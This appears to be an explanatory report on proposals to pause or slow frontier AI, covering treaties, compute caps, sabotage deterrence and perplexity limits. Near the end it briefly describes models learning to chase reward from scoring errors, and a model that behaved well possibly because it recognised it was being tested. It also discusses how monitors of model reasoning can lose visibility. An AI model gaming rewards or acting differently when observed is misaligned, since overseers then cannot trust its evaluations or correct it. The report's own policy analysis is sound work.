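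A country could instead try to stop its rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that sabotage would delay a rival by more than a few months, and points out that countries have rarely carried out such strikes, even when they had good strategic reasons to.

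### Money already committed

If OpenAI stopped training new models for six months, it would still owe about $25 billion, half of its compute commitment for 2026. It could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, so the money would not be wasted, but the company would have less to show the investors who are paying for growth.

The public has a large stake too. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth was in those shares. If they fell by a quarter, Americans would lose about 8% of their wealth, and few governments would willingly cause that. Amodei says AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, so even simple restrictions meet fierce resistance, a problem he calls "the trap". Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of warning about AI in public while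 paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Part of this pressure would disappear if every company paused, since customers would have no better model to switch to. Investors would still lose money, because share prices reflect the growth they expect from the whole industry. Committed spending would therefore make even a joint slowdown expensive, though still possible.

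### How quickly others follow

If the leading companies paused, the companies behind them could catch up. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which in August 2026 trailed the American leaders by about four months, perhaps more. Methods spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and theft. Companies also train their models on the output of stronger ones, which is called distillation. Once a company has released a model's parameters, nobody can recall them.

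Suppose the leaders pause for six months while the followers, who are four months behind, keep improving at their usual pace. The followers catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the pause ends, so the pause has delayed the frontier by four months. A two-year pause would cause the same delay, because the followers would lead once they had caught up. If the followers can progress without the leaders, the longest delay the leaders can cause by themselves is equal to the followers' lag.

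Chinese companies might not overtake American ones during an American pause. mtslive points out in *America First* that if Chinese companies improve mainly by distilling American models, they would catch up and then have nothing better to copy, so a six-month pause would delay the frontier by nearly six months. The actual delay would probably be shorter because Chinese companies also do original research, but having much less hardware would slow them down.

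Contributors to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argue that AI competition isn't a race, because it has no finish line and rivals rapidly copy what the leader knows. If so, a country that falls a few months behind can recover, which makes slowing less frightening. In an intelligence explosion, however, a few months' lead could become decisive.

### The open letter of March 2023

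The clearest test of whether companies would stop voluntarily is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The institute called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors". If companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

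The letter has 31,810 signatures. The signatories include Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the sceptic Gary Marcus. The Decoder also found the names of three Google DeepMind researchers and the head of Stability AI, which makes image generators.

No leading company paused after the open letter asked them to. AI companies kept accelerating development and invested heavily in infrastructure, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and Musk launched his own developer, xAI, within months. The best models' time horizons then grew faster than before.

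The letter changed none of the payoffs in the first table. It included no way to check who had stopped and no penalty for continuing, and every company could wait for the other "key actors" to go first. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. Two months later they signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, but it committed them to nothing. A pause would also have affected companies unequally. Those with weaker models could have kept training until they matched GPT-4, while OpenAI, which already had it, would have had to stop at once.

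The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the companies might like a pause but felt unable to stop while others continued. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, an argument that would be harder to make now that the gap may be four months. The letter attracted attention from governments, but none imposed a moratorium.

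Its failure is good evidence that companies will not stop because outsiders ask them to, but little evidence of what they would do under a law or a verifiable agreement.

### The view that slowing would be wrong

Some people would oppose a slowdown even if it were easy. Mark Zuckerberg, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that the main danger is too few people controlling superintelligence, and that restricting what individuals can use leads "down the path of centralization and lack of checks and balances". One person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but he expects courts to become fairer if everyone has one. He also expects AI to bring cures for disease much sooner, and wants safety measures that work "without slowing the pace of model innovation".

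Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Pavan Kushwaha, who runs a cybersecurity company, told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race* that AI already benefits healthcare, science and education, so halting it would mean giving up a lot. The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputes the danger itself, and has published research challenging the claim that AI which improves its own software will become autonomous and all-powerful.

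Delay means losing some of AI's benefits, but how much that matters depends on the size of the risk. Someone who thinks a disaster would destroy a century of those benefits should accept a year's delay if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point, while someone who thinks the risk is close to zero should accept no delay. Zuckerberg's argument also assumes that people can control the systems they receive. If they can't, giving everyone a superintelligence would not create a balance of power between people. The argument about China has a similar weakness, because a country gains nothing by winning the race if it then loses control of the system it built.

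### Impossible, or only impossible alone

Competition between companies and rivalry between countries make it unsafe for any of them to stop alone for long, but don't rule out all of them stopping together. In both tables, the two companies do better when both pause than when both continue.

What a joint pause would need depends on which table is closer to the truth. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a July 2026 march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's, in which protesters demanded that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly did. Such promises could work if the companies fear disaster enough, because none would gain by breaking them. Otherwise, the promises would have no effect without penalties for breaking them.

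The spread of methods is a harder problem. It means an agreement has to include the Chinese companies, and it gets worse each year because the cost of matching an earlier model is falling quickly. An agreement among eight companies might be enough today but not in 2032.

The claim that nobody could build an institution in time depends on when the first TED-AI arrives. Anthropic points out that past arms control verification systems took decades to build, and adds, "We don't have that long." Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that American and Chinese inspectors could start work inside the companies without any new technology, and that only political will is missing. If the first TED-AI arrives in 2027, even two years of negotiation would be too long. If it arrives in 2036, governments have about ten years, roughly the time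 between the Cuban missile crisis and the first US treaty limiting missile defences.

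## The case that development could be slowed

Those ten years would help only if governments had something they could control. Many researchers think they do, because frontier AI depends on scarce hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs. The chips go into data centres large enough to monitor from space, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests doing under a future agreement. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier research.

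A government could therefore slow frontier AI by controlling a few factories, data centres and companies, without watching everyone who owns a computer. But this advantage is shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 140 in six years. China is also trying to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home, as Kyle Chan told a congressional committee. This effort threatens plans that deny China chips more than plans that include China.

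### Slowing American companies first

The US government could act without waiting for anyone else. In July 2026, a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules for American companies.

| Rule | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Whether any chips are training models |
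| Compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its chips |
| Only older models in research | Models must have finished training nine months before they help with AI research | What the company's own AI is working on |
| Risk limit | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | The company's plans and safeguards |

The pause would take almost no preparation, so the AI Futures Project would use it as a stopgap while auditors prepared for one of the other rules. The compute shares would leave companies 5% of their chips for making models more capable. Companies would also have to publish their safety research, because a regulator could not reliably tell it apart from work on capabilities, and a company has little reason to pay for an improvement that its competitors will get for free. Even so, the AI Futures Project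 assumes the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the chips would.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute for research. Under this rule, its research compute would in effect fall to 10%, a sixth of the old level. By Cotra's formula, if labour stayed the same, research output would fall to the square root of one sixth, or about 41% of its old level. The real fall would probably be larger, because AI systems that do research also need chips.

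The rule about older models would have little effect while progress was slow. But in an intelligence explosion, a nine-month-old model would be far behind the newest one, so the rule would slow research greatly. People who doubt that an explosion will happen should therefore find the rule easier to accept.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, since a slower pace is only a rough substitute for safety. If each of three companies ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the total risk would be

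1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 40%

In the group's example, this is down from 75% at full speed, but it is still an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Independent assessors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for low numbers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a more conditional approach, in which companies would move chips and staff away from automated AI research only if that research passed a threshold for severe risk.

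If China refused to slow down, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if it had no new American models and methods to copy. American rules alone could therefore slow development for about a year.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's main proposal, "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group puts the chance of Plan A or something similar happening at 5% to 20%.

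In the scenario, an American president proposes the deal in the late 2020s. China accepts because it also fears losing control of AI and prefers an enforced tie to losing the race. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them into data centres that both sides could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of chips. Each country would regulate its own companies, but they would raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of TED-AI and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

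Other countries that joined would get access to AI and a share of the wealth. A country that refused would have trouble buying chips, because the factories would sell only to licensed customers. If the deal collapsed, the world might by then have 10 or 100 times as much compute, so a new race would go much faster than the old one. To prevent this, the plan would have both sides destroy the data centres they had built since signing.

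The missing 1.5% of chips is a more awkward problem. Suppose one country hid all of them. If methods improved by a factor of *m* each year, the hidden chips would have as much effective compute as the world's entire original stock after

t = ln(1 / 0.015) / ln(m)

With *m* at 2.5, roughly the recent rate, this takes 4.6 years. With *m* at 1.5, it takes a little over ten. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which seems plausible if the deal also slows progress in methods. But the plan requires companies to publish all their AI research. This would help inspectors and safety researchers and discourage companies from paying for improvements, but it would also make hidden chips more valuable, because a secret project could use every new method.

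Friedman objects on more basic grounds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that China would want access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. He also puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan.

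### Aguirre's limits on compute

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a simpler rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which would limit training a model to 10²⁷ FLOP and running one to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A government would set these limits by law, and he argues that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. Countries that refused the limits would depend on the same companies for their chips, so withholding chips would be the obvious penalty.

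A technical appendix to Keep the Future Human counts more than the final training run toward its limit on training compute. If a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, the compute used for that other model counts too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. Otherwise a company could stay under the limit by splitting one large project into several small ones. The limit on compute for running models is equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and applies to a whole system of connected models, so a company could not avoid it by dividing the work among thousands of cooperating copies.

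The training limit is almost exactly the estimated size of today's largest run, GPT-6 Astra's. It would stop runs from growing but leave developers free to find better methods. If TED-AI needs a thousand times today's effective compute, as assumed earlier, reaching it would take 2.9 years at recent rates. With training compute fixed and methods improving 2.5-fold a year, it would take 7.5 years. The limit would then delay TED-AI from late 2029 to mid-2034, which is useful but still before the end of 2036. Methods might also improve more slowly without larger runs, which would lengthen the delay. A longer delay would otherwise require lowering the limit over time or restricting research as well.

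### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost any other organisation, proposes to do both. Under its draft treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. That is also less than the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. People could keep using existing models.

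Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at half speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore break the rules by training a small model unnoticed on a permitted number of chips, but could not quickly train one above the main limit.

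The most controversial part is a ban on research into more capable general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. The treaty would exempt narrower work, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match GPT-6 Astra in a little over six years. A single discovery could equal years of ordinary progress. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

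The United States and China would lead the agreement and then bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Members would therefore put pressure on countries that refused to join, starting with export controls and sanctions. If a country were building superintelligence and nothing else had worked, they could resort to cyberattacks or military strikes on its facilities. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

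Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. The treaty would also leave existing chips in use, so a country that broke it openly could quickly start a large training run. Dismantling the chips and factories would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but would also take away the AI people already use.

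### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose sabotage as the main means of restraint, in a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Countries would use spies to monitor one another's projects. A country that found a rival building superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to wreck its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that the clearest reason to attack would be a huge number of AIs designing the next generation without human help.

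The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND doubt that this would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose a country gains *V* if its project succeeds, rivals have a probability *q* of stopping it, and being stopped costs the country *K* on top of the lost programme. Deterrence works only if

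qK > (1 − q)V

If *K* is zero, the country should race even when rivals are very likely to stop it. If *q* is 80%, *K* has to be more than a quarter of *V* to deter it, which is a lot when the prize is world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful against a determined country, which would have to spend heavily on defences and so reveal its intentions.

Spies may also misjudge what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials because it needed much less hardware than they expected. False alarms are just as serious. Suppose one in 50 large projects is a real attempt at superintelligence, and spies identify 90% of the real ones but also wrongly suspect 10% of the others. Only about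 16% of their alarms would then be real. Attacking at once would usually hit a harmless project, though a government that waited for better evidence might lose everything.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would reduce them. They also expect an intelligence explosion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. This is a fair defence of the inspections but a weaker one of the threats, because a mistaken alarm does far more harm if governments have prepared to attack in response.

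The threat to sabotage a rival's project may not be believable. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that deterrence requires each country to be confident that its rival takes superintelligence seriously and would risk a war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Deterrence could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that countries might learn to defend their projects against spies and hackers, leaving missile strikes as the only threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, since countries could deliberately keep their projects visible and open to sabotage. That would require cooperation, and countries that can cooperate so closely could probably agree on limits too.

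### What earlier agreements achieved

Supporters of a slowdown often point out that people have held back other technologies. The 2023 open letter gave human cloning and germline editing (changing genes that children will inherit) as examples of technologies society had paused. MIRI bases most of its draft treaty on arms control.

| What governments or scientists restrained | How long it lasted | Commercial value | How easy it is to check |
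|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning people | Nearly 30 years so far | Small | Hard during the work, easy once there is a child to test |
| Editing inherited genes | Mostly since 2015, with one known breach in 2018 | Small but growing | Hard, since a small laboratory is enough |
| American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | About three decades, until 2026 | None | Fairly easy, since inspectors can count missiles |
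| Iran's nuclear programme | Just over two years in full | Some, through nuclear power | Fairly easy at declared sites |

Human cloning is the most complete success in restraining a technology. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. But hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, and no country feared that cloning would give a rival a military advantage.

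The record on germline editing is more mixed. Leading scientists called for restraint in 2015. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The case shows that a single researcher can break a norm, but also that his own government may punish him. In 2025, American start-ups began raising money to study embryo editing, so the norm may weaken as the technology's commercial value grows.

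Frontier AI is worth vastly more than cloning or embryo editing, so a government that restricted it would face far stronger opposition than one that banned cloning. But AI is easier to control in one respect, because a frontier training run needs a building full of rare chips, while a clinic can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory. Research on better AI methods is more like cloning and embryo editing, since a few people with modest equipment can do it in private.

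Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for an agreement between rivals who distrust each other. The START treaties limited American and Russian weapons almost continuously from the 1990s until the last one expired in 2026, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. Each side kept enough weapons to destroy the other, so neither had to give up its security to sign. A country that stopped short of superintelligence would not have that protection if its rival cheated. The Iran deal collapsed after the United States withdrew, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance, so good inspections are not enough to preserve an agreement when a new government opposes it.

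Kokotajlo thinks restraint is more attractive with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country's own missiles are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president cannot easily use them to become a dictator at home. Superintelligence could turn on the country that built it, and it could help a president become a dictator, so a country has reasons to limit its own AI even if it expects to win the race. This argument is persuasive only to leaders who believe these dangers are real.

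### Which plans could be ready in time

The plans that governments could start soonest would buy the least time.

| Plan | Time needed to set up | Delay it might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| American rules | Little for a pause, longer for risk limits | About a year if China does not join |
| Plan A | One to two years for the checking technology, plus negotiations | About ten years |
| Aguirre's limits | Perhaps a year for an American law, longer for an international one | Four or five years if methods keep improving |
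| MIRI's treaty | Probably several years, since countries would adopt it in stages | Decades |
| Sabotage | Almost none in its crudest form | Months for one attack, possibly years if the threat works |

(The set-up times for Aguirre's limits and the treaty are rough guesses, because neither proposal includes a timetable.)

If the November forecasts are right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a new treaty probably won't be ready in time. The US government could still order a pause. If that gave engineers an extra year, they might just have time to finish the technology for verifying compliance with a deal, provided that diplomats negotiated in the meantime. Without that technology, the AI Futures Project thinks an international halt might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, because neither could confirm what the other's chips were doing.

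Small differences between forecasts greatly change the chance that an agreement would come in time. Suppose an agreement took three years and came into force at the end of 2029. Its chance of arriving before the automated coder (AC) was about even on Lifland's August forecast, but only a little over 10% on Kokotajlo's. Both men have since moved to earlier dates. An agreement that arrived after the AC could still delay TED-AI, but AI would already be speeding up the research the agreement was meant to restrain.

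If TED-AI does not arrive until 2036 or later, governments have time for any of these plans, including a treaty that takes five years to negotiate. Waiting would still make inspection harder, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller data centres. The equipment for checking compliance with Plan A would initially cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox, or under a fifth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute for 2026. Governments could start building it before agreeing on any limit.

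## Whether a limit could be measured and enforced

Before inspectors can enforce a limit, governments have to decide what to measure. They could limit the compute that goes into one training run, all the compute a company uses for research, or how capable its models are. Compute is much easier to count, but people worry about capability, and developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability.

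### Counting the compute in a training run

A simple rule gives the compute needed to train a language model on text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, the computer does about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or FLOP.

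An inspector who cannot examine the model can start from the hardware instead:

training compute = chips × operations per second × fraction of full speed × seconds

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia chips for about 54 days, and each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Judging by the computation needed for a model of that size and that amount of training data, the chips averaged about a third of full speed, which is normal. If chips running at normal speed could have done three times the computation the training needed, an inspector would have had reason to ask what else they were doing.

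California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reaching it would take about 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at half their peak speed. The law gives developers above the threshold extra safety duties, but it does not stop anyone from training a larger model.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

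As methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer that obeyed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could build a model that would take 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with today's methods. That is nearly three times the estimated compute used in the largest training run so far.

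The estimate that methods improve threefold a year is probably out of date. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold. Cotra's work on Anthropic suggests a similar figure. She thinks methods there are improving two to three times as fast as before, and at twice the speed, a threefold yearly gain becomes 3², or ninefold. If the true rate is tenfold, the computing power allowed under a cap could do as much after three years as a thousand times that amount could when the cap was set.

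| Yearly gain from methods | What a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is worth after three years | H100s then needed to match a model that takes 26,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1,600 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 950 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁹ | 26 |

The figure of 26 chips is almost certainly too low, because some methods help mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient but a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. A project with a thousandth of the chips would lose some of the gain, while a company training at the cap would keep nearly all of it.

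A fixed cap on training compute also delays TED-AI less when methods improve faster. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, freezing training compute would delay a thousandfold increase in effective compute by more than four years. If they improve tenfold a year, the increase would take three years instead of 1.8, a delay of little more than one year.

Anthropic has since provided better evidence that caps are weakening. On 4 December its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that since June Anthropic has wanted the legal threshold lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP. If methods improve tenfold a year, that reduction would offset only one year of progress.

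In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning and thinks the disclosure is very bad news for plans that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, for instance, would publish research methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and inspectors missed 1.5% of them, those 300,000 chips could carry out 11 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. A reader replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, so it could probably copy known methods much sooner than it could overtake the companies that invented them.

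### Why research compute is harder to cap

Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s, running at half speed, could do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, it could still do nearly 160 runs at the limit, or many thousands of small experiments.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to get around a cap on single runs. If the cap covers only the initial training on text, known as pretraining, a developer can use as much compute as it likes afterwards. Even if the cap covers both stages, the developer could train several specialised models, each within the limit, and then train the next model on their best answers. To prevent this, Aguirre proposes counting the compute behind any model that supplied training data. Inspectors would then have to trace where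 the data came from, which is much harder than counting chips.

A cap on a company's total research compute would cover experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning together. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research because of these uses, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). To separate research from ordinary business, inspectors would need records of who sent each request and why, because a chip does the same kind of calculation when it answers a customer's question as when it runs an AI system doing research.

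This kind of cap would also weaken, though more slowly. In Cotra's formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, research output doubles if research labour becomes four times as productive. To keep output where it was, the regulator would have to cut research compute by three-quarters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could move its chips back to research as soon as the rule ended, causing progress to jump. They call this unused capacity an overhang.

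### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on capability applies however little compute a model took to train, but developers and regulators would have to agree on how to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. He published the company's own figures with the proposal.

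Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* tokens that it did not see in training. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a passage, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might assign probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

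The loss that OpenAI reports, also called log-perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732, about halfway from Astra's loss to 0.70.

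Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and keep to it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not propose a number for the limit or a date. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly that limits on how far AI exceeds people should loosen only as safeguards improve. They wrote that even a perfectly well-intentioned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

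Perplexity has two advantages as a measure. Unlike a benchmark score, it probably won't reach a ceiling soon, because there is usually room to predict text a little better. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they would have some warning if a model was likely to be unusually capable.

Companies cannot directly compare their published figures, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1 and 0.77, and the second company's model looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues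 think an independent body could fairly easily create a test text for all the companies.

OpenAI's own trend is also a little odd. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, as Mowshowitz observes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. If the curve is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from what it did after pretraining.

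### Kaplan's objections

That is the main objection in Anthropic's reply of 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses, but saw three drawbacks to using the measure for a limit. The table gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

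| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable because of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern in Claude models, with three versions of Claude Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses.

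Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A capability four years away at full speed would then be at most about eight years away. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, particularly if companies put all their effort into methods the limit still allows.

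Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate perplexity and lose almost nothing by doing so. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could instead change the last stage of pretraining, or train the model to do something slightly different from predicting the next token. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so the company would lose nothing. To make a model look weaker on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors have a better chance of detecting.

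Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Honest changes would be harder for them to handle. For example, a company might adopt a new training objective because it works better, which would change what the old measure means.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, for four models that went through later training at about the same time. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Claude Fable 5.2.

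Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Stronger pretraining also has dangers, since OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitors improve with pretraining too. It is hard to tell from this evidence which kind of training is more dangerous, but companies under a perplexity limit would clearly have a reason to do more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they could also spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train models.

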